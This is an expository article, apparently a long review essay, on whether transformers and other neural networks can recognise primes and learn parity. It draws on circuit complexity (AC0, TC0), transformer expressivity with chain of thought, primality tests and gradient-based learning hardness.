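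When all divisors were equally common in training, the base-10 model sorted pairs into the same groups as well as before, but its answer for a whole group changed from one epoch to the next. For pairs with no common factor, it answered 1 at epoch 266 but 73 two epochs later, and its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81 to 4 per cent. In the natural distribution, the correct answer for a group is also its most common member, but the equal frequencies removed that cue.

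Later work used the same set-up for other questions. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) used Charton's 22 divisors in base 1,000 as its reference point, and *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) applied the method to remainders of powers. For the later paper *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Ashvni Narayanan trained models in every base from 2 to 57 on long jumps in the Collatz sequence. Accuracy was 99.7 per cent in bases 24 and 32 but 25 per cent in base 3. In every base, the models learned the same classes of input in the same order. The inputs in each class share a binary ending, which is easier to detect in an even base.

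A suitable base can also reduce the number of examples needed. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained transformers on a single Collatz step and counted how many different integers they needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on new ones. They needed about 400 in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8. To compute 3n + 1 by hand, one works from the right and carries. In base 6, the carry out of each place depends only on the digit there. In base 8, it sometimes also depends on the carry coming in, so a change in the last digit can affect the whole result. When the task used 5n + 1 instead, multiples of 5 became the easy bases, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez had predicted. With enough data, the transformers reached full accuracy on the 3n + 1 task in every base tested, so the encoding affected only the amount of data needed.

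### Classifying integers by remainder

A system that cannot tell whether a number is divisible by 3 is unlikely to recognise primes. In *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several systems to find remainders for integers up to about 4.3 billion. Given decimal digits as input, BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on text, always identified numbers correctly as odd or even, but it found the remainder after division by 3 only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

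Adding the digit sum to the input raised BERT's score to 100 per cent. A small layered network stayed at chance until Wu and colleagues gave it the remainder of the digit sum, which is itself the answer. Automated machine-learning services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft scored about 35 per cent with digits alone and 100 per cent with the digit sum.

Wu and colleagues also fitted a linear formula to sines and cosines of the number, and 150 examples were enough for perfect results. But the cosine of 2πn/3 is 1 when 3 divides n and −1/2 when it doesn't, so this input already shows whether n is divisible by 3. They concluded that good performance depends on features chosen with knowledge of the problem.

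That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. In *On the Construction of Numerical Models through a Prime Convolutional Approach*, Almhaithawi, Bertini and colleagues (2023) gave a five-layer network the plain binary digits of numbers below a million. It found the remainders for every divisor from 2 to 10 with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy. The network had trained on about two-thirds of the numbers in that range, far denser coverage than anyone could manage for numbers up to 4.3 billion. The results also depended on training with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Plain gradient descent did no better than guessing for 3, 5, 7 and 9. With decimal digits, even Adam reached an accuracy of only 54 per cent for 3 and 16 per cent for 7.

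Almhaithawi and colleagues got perfect scores for all nine divisors with a convolutional network and an encoding that lists how often each prime divides a number. For example, 20, which is 2 × 2 × 5, becomes 2, 0, 1 followed by zeros. The network received eight consecutive numbers in this form. In the run from 20 to 27, the entry for 7 is positive only at 21, one step after 20, so 20 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. A later paper, *Prime Convolutional Model* (Panelli, Almhaithawi and colleagues, 2025), describes mathematically when this design succeeds. The encoding would be useless for testing whether a network can learn primality, because a prime's list is a single 1 among zeros.

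### Images that an encoder barely separates

Many vision-language models use an image encoder to turn a picture into vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model can use. CLIP, a widely used encoder, was trained to match pictures with captions. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of different pictures to which CLIP gives nearly the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). To check that the pictures differed, they also required a similarity below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions.

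They used 150 such pairs to write 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent correctly. The models, all from 2023, scored a point only if they were right about both pictures in a pair. All except GPT-4V and Gemini did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Larger versions of CLIP improved on colour and the state of objects but not on the other seven kinds of detail, which included counting. The two models that used CLIP directly tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP.

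The vectors in these pairs are close but not identical, so the data-processing inequality does not prove that the details were lost. CLIP's vectors may contain the details in a form that the language model cannot easily use. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) found that when the visual representations include less context, the language model can make up for much of the deficiency.

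In other cases the encoder's output contains the information the task requires. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested vision-language models on six visual tasks, such as choosing which of four marked points corresponds to a point in another picture. The models often performed at chance, although comparing their encoders' outputs directly gave good answers. The visual information at each layer of the full model supported about the same accuracy as in the encoder, so Fu and colleagues concluded that the language model was failing to use this information.

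Information from the encoder can be lost before the model answers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about object outlines builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) traced failures in matching objects across pictures to a small set of attention units that compare the images, and training those units repaired one kind of matching. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models match things best when those things have clear names, which would explain why a distinctive shape without a name can be lost between the encoder and the answer.

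### Telling a missing input from an unused one

A network can use only the data that enter it after any cropping, rounding or splitting into tokens. If a prime and a composite in the test set produce identical input, no system can classify every case correctly. To find the best accuracy that any system could reach, one can group the test cases by identical input, count the cases with the more common label in each group, and divide the sum of these counts by the number of test cases. For example, if four-digit numbers are cut down to their last two digits, composites outnumber primes for every ending, so no system can beat the 88.2 per cent it would get by always answering "composite".

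Photographs rarely match exactly, so for images we have to search for near-matches like those Tong and colleagues collected. A near-match is a reason for suspicion but not proof.

If no group contains inputs with different labels, the next step is to try to get the answer from the same input by another method. For numbers, an ordinary program that gets the answer shows that the input contains enough information. For images, one can train a small classifier on the encoder's output. If it succeeds on new images, the output contains the information, but if it fails, a better classifier might still succeed. Success also doesn't show that the network worked anything out. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that such a classifier could read certain remainders equally well from a trained encoder, from one with random weights and from the raw digits.

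Changing only the detail that determines the correct answer shows whether a system responds to that detail. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) did this with well-known visual illusions. Many models gave the same answer as before, which suggests that they were recalling the familiar illusion instead of examining the picture.

Adding something to the input can also show whether information was missing. By the data-processing inequality, a quantity calculated from the existing input adds no information about the situation, so if it raises accuracy, the input already contained the necessary information but the system could not extract it. For example, adding the digit sum raised BERT's accuracy from 34 to 100 per cent. If only a new measurement helps, such as a sharper scan of the third digit of 7,919, the information was probably missing. Grouping the cases by identical input can confirm this.

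## What a network can compute in a fixed number of steps

The digits of 7,919 are enough to determine that it is prime, but a network has to compute the answer from them. Each forward pass uses the same number of layers, whether the input has four digits or 300.

A network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, if the layer is wide enough. This is the best-known universal approximation theorem, and people sometimes cite such theorems to argue that a network can compute anything. For whole numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, a network that recognises primes is easy to build by hand, with one hidden unit for each prime. With three digits, the unit for 5, which is 101 in binary, adds 1 for each digit that matches 101, subtracts 1 for each that doesn't, and responds only if the total is 3. The network outputs "prime" if any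 unit responds.

This network is a lookup table. It needs four units for numbers below 8 and 1,028 for numbers of up to 13 binary digits, a range that includes 7,919. For numbers of up to 20 decimal digits, it needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁸. Mehta and colleagues' factor-finder grows more slowly because it needs units only for primes up to the square root of the largest number in the range, but a version for 20-digit numbers would still need 455 million units, and each further digit would roughly triple that. The theorem guarantees that a large enough network exists for each range but puts no useful limit on its size. To judge an architecture, we need to know how fast the network must grow as the numbers get longer.

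### Circuits of fixed depth

Complexity theorists study this kind of growth with Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of gates that each take some bits and output one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists consider families with one circuit for every length. A family has polynomial size if the size of its circuits stays below some fixed power of the input length, such as its cube.

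AC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. TC0 is defined in the same way but also allows majority gates, which test whether most of their inputs are 1.

Parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. A majority gate with some inputs fixed at 0 or 1 can test whether at least k of the remaining bits are 1, for any chosen k. The number of ones is odd exactly when, for some odd k, at least k bits are 1 but fewer than k + 1 are. A circuit can run all these tests at the same time and combine the results in a few more layers.

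Aaronson's *The arc of complexity is long, but it bends toward lower bounds* describes a weakness of AC0 circuits that helps explain why they fail at parity. These circuits respond in almost the same way to truly random bits and to bits that look random in every small group but are not random overall. As Minsky and Papert's argument showed, a group that omits even one bit reveals nothing about parity, so an AC0 circuit can detect almost nothing about it.

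Multiplication and division of whole numbers are in TC0, so a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can check whether 89 divides 7,921. A larger circuit can check all possible divisors at once with little extra depth, but it needs a separate copy of the division circuit for each one, and the number of possible divisors grows exponentially with the number of digits. Trial division therefore gives a shallow circuit that is far too large for TC0.

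### What is proved about primality

In *A Lower Bound for Primality*, Allender, Saks and Shparlinski (1999) proved that primality is not in AC0. They showed that a circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates could compute majority if it could include gates that recognise primes. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky had already shown that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, so they cannot recognise primes either.

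To decide whether at least half of 100 bits are ones, it is enough to know the remainders when the number of ones is divided by 3, 5 and 7. Since 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, every count from 0 to 100 gives a different combination of remainders.

To find the remainder when the number of ones is divided by 3, the circuit puts a zero between neighbouring bits and treats the result as a binary number. The original bits now stand for 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, which all leave 1 on division by 3, so the new number has the same remainder as the number of ones. Similar spacing works for 5 and 7. The circuit can then subtract each possible remainder from the new number and check whether the difference is a multiple of the prime.

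The prime-recognising gates do this last check. To test whether x is a multiple of p, the circuit adds random multiples of p to x, or subtracts them, and checks whether any of the results are prime. If x is a multiple of p, so are all the results, and the only possible prime among them is p itself, which the circuit ignores. If x is not a multiple of p, a theorem about primes in evenly spaced sequences guarantees that a reasonable share of the results are prime. For example, 7,921 − 14 is 7,907, which is prime, so 7,921 is not a multiple of 7. Adding or subtracting multiples of 7 from 7,917, which is 7 × 1,131, can never give a prime other than 7.

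For a number with b binary digits, the circuit runs b⁴ attempts in parallel. This makes an error so unlikely that some fixed choice of the random multiples must work for every input of that length. The proof shows that this choice exists but does not give an efficient way to find it.

The result is stronger than exclusion from AC0 because it still holds if the circuit also has gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is a multiple of some fixed prime, such as 2. To recognise primes written in binary, any such circuit of fixed depth needs a number of gates exponential in some power of the number's length.

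Allender and colleagues showed that primality is at least as hard as anything in TC0, which leaves open whether it is in TC0. In 1999, they could place it in P, the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, only by assuming the Extended Riemann Hypothesis. Agrawal and colleagues removed that assumption in 2002. The running time of their first version grew roughly as the twelfth power of the number of digits, and *The PRIMES Challenge*, from Texas A&M University, offered 100 dollars for a method whose running time grew only as the third power. A later version of the proof lowered the exponent to about 7.5, so doubling the number of digits multiplies the time by about 180. Being in P limits the total number of steps, but many steps may have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

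No published proof seems to place primality either inside or outside TC0. A proof that it is outside would also show that some problem in NP, a class that contains P, is beyond small circuits of fixed depth whose only extra gates test whether 6 divides the number of ones. This follows because TC0 includes everything these circuits can do. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington (2004), nobody could rule out that such circuits solve every problem in NP, although the notes call this an "absurd possibility". Later lower bounds apply to a class somewhat larger than NP, but not to NP itself.

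### One forward pass of a transformer

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, argue that circuits are better suited to analysing transformers than grammars and automata, the older way of classifying problems. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, in a fixed number of stages, much as a circuit of fixed depth does. What it can compute depends heavily on its precision, the number of bits it uses to store each internal value.

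*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) assumed that a transformer's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to number the positions. It proved that a single forward pass can then solve only problems in TC0, because threshold circuits of fixed depth can carry out each layer's operations and the number of layers is fixed. It also suggested that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits, so the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train on a huge scale may also restrict what they can compute.

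*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes account of the rounding after every addition. Llama 2, a language model from 2023, uses a 16-bit number format that has no value between 256 and 258. If a program in this format adds ones to a running total, the total stops at 256, because 257 rounds down. Li and colleagues proved that with constant precision and this kind of rounding, a forward pass can solve only problems in AC0. For logarithmic precision, they confirmed the TC0 limit under the same rounding, but only for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent.

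No family of transformers with a fixed number of layers, constant precision and polynomial width can recognise binary primes of every length in one forward pass. This follows from the AC0 result and the lower bound for primality, and doesn't depend on any conjecture. With logarithmic precision, the same conclusion would follow if primality were outside TC0, but nobody has proved that it is.

Until recently, TC0 was known only as an upper limit for transformers with logarithmic precision. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that such transformers, at fixed depth, solve exactly the problems in TC0 when the input is padded with polynomially many blank symbols, which give the network more positions to compute in. The proof used an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions. Svete, Merrill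 and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, extended the result to the softmax attention of real models and found that extra width made no difference. With constant precision, padded transformers match AC0 instead.

These exact results require that a simple procedure can generate the network for each input length. Otherwise, the answers could be built in. Svete and colleagues give the example of numbering all programs and asking, for an input of N ones, whether program N ever stops. No algorithm can answer this for every N, but a family of circuits can if the circuit for each length has the right answer wired into it. Under this requirement, padded transformers with logarithmic precision can recognise primes of every length if and only if primality is in TC0, which has been neither proved nor disproved.

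A network can also gain depth by running the same block of layers several times. If the number of repetitions grows as a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length, padded transformers can solve the same problems as correspondingly deeper classes of circuits. Together these classes make up NC, the problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel. Whether primality is in NC also appears to be open.

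### What written steps add

A language model that writes out a chain of thought runs a new forward pass for every token, and each pass can use what the earlier ones produced. This lets the model do more sequential computation than its layers allow in a single pass.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Gu and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions whose value is a remainder on division by a prime. They proved that fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomial width cannot evaluate such expressions at every length without writing out intermediate steps. The proof assumes that the class TC0 is smaller than NC1, which most theorists believe but no one has proved. NC1 includes the evaluation of logical formulas. Feng and colleagues showed how to translate any logical formula into an arithmetic expression with the same value, so a transformer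 that could evaluate all the expressions could also evaluate all the formulas.

The benefit of writing intermediate steps depends on how many the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a logarithmic number adds little. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Since primality is in P, some transformer can recognise primes of every length if it may write enough steps. The proof uses idealised attention and a slightly altered normalisation step.

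Li and colleagues gave a different construction, in which every token records the output of one gate in a circuit. The information attached to each position specifies which two earlier values to fetch and how to combine them. This method uses many tokens. Schoolbook multiplication of two 67-digit binary numbers uses 4,489 AND gates, so 66 such multiplications would take almost 300,000 tokens before any additions or remainders. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of the most text that a real model can handle at once. A model that wrote its intermediate results as decimal numbers would need far fewer tokens but more computation in each forward pass.

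Li and colleagues also proved that a constant-precision transformer that writes only a logarithmic number of steps still cannot compute anything outside AC0. There are only polynomially many chains of that length, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the transformer would have written. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer that repeats its layers internally instead of writing steps can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in as many rounds as the chain has steps.

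The table applies these results to primes written in binary. Every row assumes a fixed number of layers and at most polynomial width.

| Transformer | Can it recognise primes of every length? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, constant precision | No | Theorem |
| Logarithmically many written steps, constant precision | No | Theorem |
| One pass, logarithmic precision | Only if primality is in TC0 | Open |
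| One pass with padding, logarithmic precision | If and only if primality is in TC0 | Open |
| Polynomially many written steps, logarithmic precision | Yes | Theorem, with idealised attention |

### Sixty-six squarings

The usual fast primality tests need far fewer steps than trial division, but most of those steps are done one after another. These tests build on Fermat's little theorem, which implies that if n is an odd prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n.

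For n = 7,921, the exponent is 7,920, or 1111011110000 in binary. The calculation starts with 2 for the first binary digit. For each later digit, it squares the current value, doubles the result if the digit is 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 7,921. The values begin 2, 8, 128, 1,084 and 2,748. After twelve squarings the result is 535. A prime would have given 1, so 7,921 is composite, although the calculation has not found the factor 89. Trial division needed 24 divisions to reach the same conclusion.

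For 7,919 the result is 1, as it must be for a prime. Some composites also pass, the smallest being 341, which is 11 × 31. The Miller–Rabin test is a stricter version that also examines values from the last few squarings. Running it with each of the twelve primes from 2 to 37 as the starting value gives the right answer for every number of up to 20 digits. The twelve runs can happen in parallel, so they don't make the sequence any longer.

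The largest 20-digit numbers have 67 binary digits, so the test takes 66 squarings in sequence. Versions of Llama 2 have 32 to 80 layers, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. Developers of leading models now often don't disclose the number. Even with 96 layers, a forward pass that followed this method would have only about one and a half layers to square a 20-digit number and find a remainder. That looks like too few, which suggests that a model answering in one pass does not carry out this test.

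The comparison would be a proof only if the sequence of squarings were unavoidable. Cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method is much faster than repeated squaring, and some encryption schemes rely on this. But Li and colleagues point out that the conjecture has conditions, for example that the divisor is the product of two primes of a certain size. A primality test must also work when the divisor is itself prime. Other tests might not use repeated squaring at all.

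A layer might also replace several squarings. Multiplying many numbers together is in TC0, so a circuit of fixed depth can raise a value to the 64th power and take the remainder once at the end. This replaces six squarings with one round, and 66 squarings with eleven, but the circuit has to handle intermediate numbers of up to 4,288 binary digits instead of 134. Nobody has shown how many transformer layers such a round would need, so we can't tell what the model can do by dividing 96 by 66.

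Li and colleagues tested transformers on repeated squaring, with primes below 1,000 as divisors. The input contained a starting number, a prime and a row of squaring symbols, and the transformer had to output the final remainder. Transformers had difficulty learning the task without written steps, but even one layer was enough when they could write the steps out. To check whether the steps helped only by providing more information during training, Li and colleagues trained other transformers to output the intermediate remainders directly, without feeding them back in. These did worse than the transformers that could build on their own written results. The small primes do not meet the conditions of the conjecture, and a large enough table could hold all the answers, so the failures may partly reflect the limits of training rather than the limits of what the layers could compute.

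### Numbers of practical size

Most of these theorems describe what happens as the input grows without limit, but real models only receive inputs of limited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out that a transformer might easily solve a problem on small inputs even if it must eventually fail on larger ones. Li and colleagues' constant-precision theorem implies that transformers cannot add up remainders in one pass at every length, but transformers in their experiments learned the task well on short sequences. They explain that a 16-bit format behaves much like logarithmic precision at those lengths.

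Trial division of a ten-digit number needs only the 9,592 primes below 100,000. Each layer of GPT-3 has 49,152 hidden units. If each unit could test one divisor, as in the hand-written factor-finder, a single layer could test them all, though the network would also need enough precision to represent the number exactly. The limits on fixed-depth computation don't rule out a correct answer for numbers of this size.

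This objection is convincing for ten-digit numbers but is weaker for longer ones. Twelve-digit numbers need 78,498 divisors, and 20-digit numbers need the 455 million mentioned earlier. In practice, encryption commonly uses primes of about 300 digits. Trial division would need about 3 × 10¹⁴⁷ units for them, and repeated squaring would take 996 squarings in sequence. Unless there is a much better parallel method, a single pass through a hundred layers cannot test such numbers reliably. For 20-digit numbers, the theorems give no usable figure, because the lower bound of Allender and colleagues does not specify how many gates a circuit needs at any particular length.

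Experiments could provide some evidence about the missing theorem. Merrill and Sabharwal proposed training transformers on problems that theorists believe to be outside TC0. If a transformer solved longer instances perfectly without written steps, that would be some evidence that the problem is in TC0. Failure on primality would be weaker evidence, because training might not have found a method that works.

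## Whether training can find the function

A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of 30 bits with 31 hidden units. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) shows more generally that one more unit than there are relevant bits is always enough. Each unit adds up the bits, shifts the total by a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The parity depends only on the number of ones, which has 31 possible values, and a weighted sum of 31 such units can rise and fall to give the right answer for each value.

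Training usually does not find these weights. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, chose a random subset of the bits in a string and trained a network to report that subset's parity. They used ten hidden units per bit, far more than the task needs. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

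### A gradient that barely depends on the target

If each one is written as −1 and each zero as +1, the parity of a subset is the product of its bits, which is −1 when the number of ones is odd. A string of 30 bits has 2³⁰ subsets, about 1.07 billion, and each defines a different parity function. Any two of these functions agree on exactly half of all strings, because their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, and this is +1 as often as −1. A network that has found 29 of 30 relevant bits is therefore right half the time, the same as one that has found none.

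Gradient descent needs the error to change when the parameters do. Suppose the loss is half the average squared difference between the network's output f(x) and the target h(x). Its derivative with respect to one parameter is the average of

(f(x) − h(x)) × g(x)

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. The target affects the result only through the average of h(x)g(x), its correlation with g. Because the parities are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of g's correlations with all 2ᵈ of them (for strings of d bits) add up to the average of g(x)². For a randomly chosen parity, the expected squared correlation is therefore that average divided by 2ᵈ. Adding this up over all the parameters gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved:

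variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

The variance measures how much the gradient differs from one target to another, and G² is the average of g(x)², summed over all the parameters. The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the parameters, so a larger network can avoid it only by making G enormous.

For 30 bits, changing the target typically moves the gradient by at most G/32,768. Training programs estimate the gradient from a batch of examples, and the estimate varies by chance from batch to batch by roughly G divided by the square root of the batch size. This noise would shrink to the size of the target's effect only with batches of about a billion examples, as many as there are 30-bit strings. For 60 bits, the target's effect shrinks to about a billionth of G, which is less than the usual rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

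### Averages and individual examples

An algorithm can find the subset quickly from the examples. Suppose the string has three bits, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for bits in the subset and 0 for the others. If the subset's bits in 110 have odd parity, s₁ + s₂ is odd. If those in 011 also have odd parity, s₂ + s₃ is odd. If those in 111 have even parity, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even, so s₃ must be 1, which makes s₂ 0 and s₁ 1. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving linear equations, does this for longer strings. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and solving the equations takes roughly 30³, or 27,000, elementary steps.

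Gradient descent averages over examples rather than combining them in this way. In the 1990s, Michael Kearns studied statistical query algorithms, which have the same restriction. They never receive individual examples. They can request the average of any bounded function of the input and its label, and they receive an answer that is correct to within some tolerance. A slightly inaccurate gradient is an answer of this kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a statistical query algorithm that can learn all parities must either make exponentially many queries or receive answers with exponentially small errors.

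Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, extended this reasoning beyond parity with a quantity they call cross-predictability. For two functions F and F′ drawn at random from a family, and a random input X, it is

E_{F,F′} [ (E_X F(X)F′(X))² ]

where E means "average". In words, it is the average squared correlation between two members of the family. For parities of random subsets of n bits it is 1/2ⁿ, the chance of drawing the same subset twice. For parities of exactly three bits out of 30 it is 1/4,060, and for parities of 15 bits, about one in 155 million. Abbe and Sandon proved that if gradient descent includes a little random noise, it cannot learn a random parity noticeably better than guessing in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, once n is large enough. That is about a billion steps for 300 bits but only eight for 30, so the theorem does not account for the failures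 at 30 bits.

Abbe and Sandon expect most questions about pictures to be easier. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights probably computes something that correlates with the colour of that pixel, so gradient descent has a starting point. For contrast, they drew dots at random on a 13 × 13 grid and trained a network to determine whether the number of dots was odd. It learned its 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

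These results depend on the noise and the averaging. In their follow-up paper, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon point out that a small variance does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails, because this method uses one example or a small batch at a time, and a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients at individual inputs. Shoshani and Shamir note that stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity if someone designs the architecture and starting weights so that the updates carry out Gaussian elimination. Nobody trains networks this way in practice, but it makes the claim "gradient descent cannot learn parity" false without further conditions.

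### Parities of a few bits

Ordinary training can often learn parity when only a few bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits in which the parity of two, three or four unknown bits determined the label. They tried 15 combinations of architecture and settings, with many batch sizes and distributions of initial weights. In every case, there was at least one learning rate at which at least five of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Simplified transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

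Accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly. Barak and colleagues found that training was making steady progress that the loss and accuracy did not show. If the networks had been searching at random until they got lucky, a few runs should have finished very early, but none did in a million trials.

The progress comes from small differences in the gradient. At the start, a hidden unit acts roughly like a vote among the bits. The gradient for its weight on a bit depends on how well the vote correlates with the target multiplied by that bit. The target is the product of the k relevant bits, so multiplying it by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by any other bit gives a product of k + 1. A vote correlates better with products of fewer bits, so the relevant weights receive slightly larger updates at each step.

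This advantage shrinks quickly as k grows. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), theorists conjecture that standard networks need on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ steps to learn the parity of k bits out of d. For 30 bits, that is about 900 steps if three of them matter and about 5 × 10²⁰ if 15 do. A wider network can save time. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes a network in which a single gradient calculation reveals which bits matter. Its formula gives a width of 1,305 hidden units for three bits out of 30 and about 2.2 billion for 15.

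A flat training curve, like the long plateau of Charton's base-1,000 model, is therefore weak evidence that a network will never learn a concept.

### When the target is fixed

The variance bound applies only when the target is one of many possible parities, so it doesn't cover the parity of all the bits, which is a single function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that a parity known in advance is not difficult. They cited an example in which a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, learned the full parity. But Shoshani and Shamir point out that standard layered networks also fail on the full parity in practice.

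Shoshani and Shamir explained this failure for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed random starting weights from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a loss that rewards correlation with the target, and a little Gaussian noise at every step. They proved that, for any fixed parity of k bits, the trained network's correlation with the target almost certainly stays below e^(−k/18), unless the width, the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in k. The gradient for a hidden unit depends on how well a weighted vote correlates with the parity. For nearly all random weights that correlation is exponentially small, so training changes the weights almost at random.

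Because the constants in the theorem are large, it applies to the full parity only from about 2,200 bits, given a million steps, noise of standard deviation 1 and one more hidden unit than there are bits. The theorem is a reason to expect failure on long strings, but it can't be used to estimate the length at which failure begins.

Whether training finds a parity can depend on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn the parity of all the bits, or all but a few, with perfect accuracy if every starting weight is randomly +1 or −1. With Gaussian starting weights, a noisy form of gradient descent fails. Shoshani and Shamir's analysis suggests a reason for the difference. If all the weights have the same size, the correlation between the weighted vote of the bits and their full parity falls only as one over the square root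 of the number of bits, which leaves a gradient large enough to follow.

Training can be hard even when the loss has no spurious local minima, which are poor solutions that every small change makes worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studied the full parity in tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs up a tree. These networks have no spurious local minima, at least among solutions of the smallest size, but every downhill path from one halfway point begins extremely flat. For n bits, the drop in the loss is proportional to at least the (n/2)th power of the distance moved. With 30 bits, a step of one tenth would lower the loss by roughly 10⁻¹⁵.

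### Learning from intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the network is also trained on the intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several pictures at once, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. They trained one version on only the final answer for 20,000 steps, and another on both the final answer and the slope of each line for 2,500 steps. The second version did better, and the gap widened rapidly as they added pictures, until the first made no progress.

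Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a stronger result for a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate parities. To find the parity of eight bits, it combines them in pairs to get four values, then two, then one. The last of these seven values is the answer. With teacher forcing, where training scores every value and supplies the correct earlier values at each step, one parameter update is enough. Without it, the number of updates grows only logarithmically, if extra data let the model check its own intermediate results.

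Kim and Suzuki gave their transformer a considerable advantage by fixing a function that turns the average of two values into their product, so it can combine two bits before any training. It only has to learn which two positions to combine at each step, and the training data supply this information one step at a time. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) similarly proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing produces a one-layer transformer that computes the parity of a whole string.

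For primes, the intermediate steps could be the successive squarings in the Fermat test. But each squaring is much harder than combining two bits, and these theorems do not cover it. Someone also has to know a method before writing out its steps. A network trained this way learns to carry out a procedure from worked examples, whereas a network trained only on the labels "prime" and "composite" would have to discover one.

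### Möbius randomness

Parity is an artificial target, but theorists have related results for a function from number theory. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. It is +1 for 7,917, which has four prime factors, −1 for the prime 7,919 and 0 for 7,921, which is 89 × 89. The closely related Liouville function counts repeated factors too, so it is never 0, and its value for 7,921 is +1.

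The signs of the Möbius function look like coin flips. The prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, is equivalent to the function's average tending to zero. The unproved Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to its running total up to N growing hardly faster than the square root of N, as a total of coin flips would. Number theorists also expect the function to have no correlation with any simple sequence, a principle they call Möbius randomness.

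*On (not) computing the Möbius function using bounded depth circuits* (Green, 2011) proved this for sequences that AC0 circuits can compute from binary digits. *On the Fourier-Walsh Spectrum of the Moebius Function* (Bourgain, 2011) proved it for monotone functions, where changing a digit from 0 to 1 can change the output from no to yes but never from yes to no. Both proofs bound how well the parity of a subset of the digits can predict μ. Green's bound covered subsets of up to roughly √n of the n digits, and Bourgain soon proved one for subsets of every size.

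Kalai, Kumar and Volk (2026), in *Möbius-Pseudorandomness for Algebraic Circuits*, used Bourgain's bounds to cover several kinds of simple polynomial in the digits. They list as open the case of AC0 circuits with extra gates that test whether a fixed prime divides the number of ones. Allender and colleagues had shown that such circuits cannot recognise primes exactly, but a function can correlate with a target without matching it exactly.

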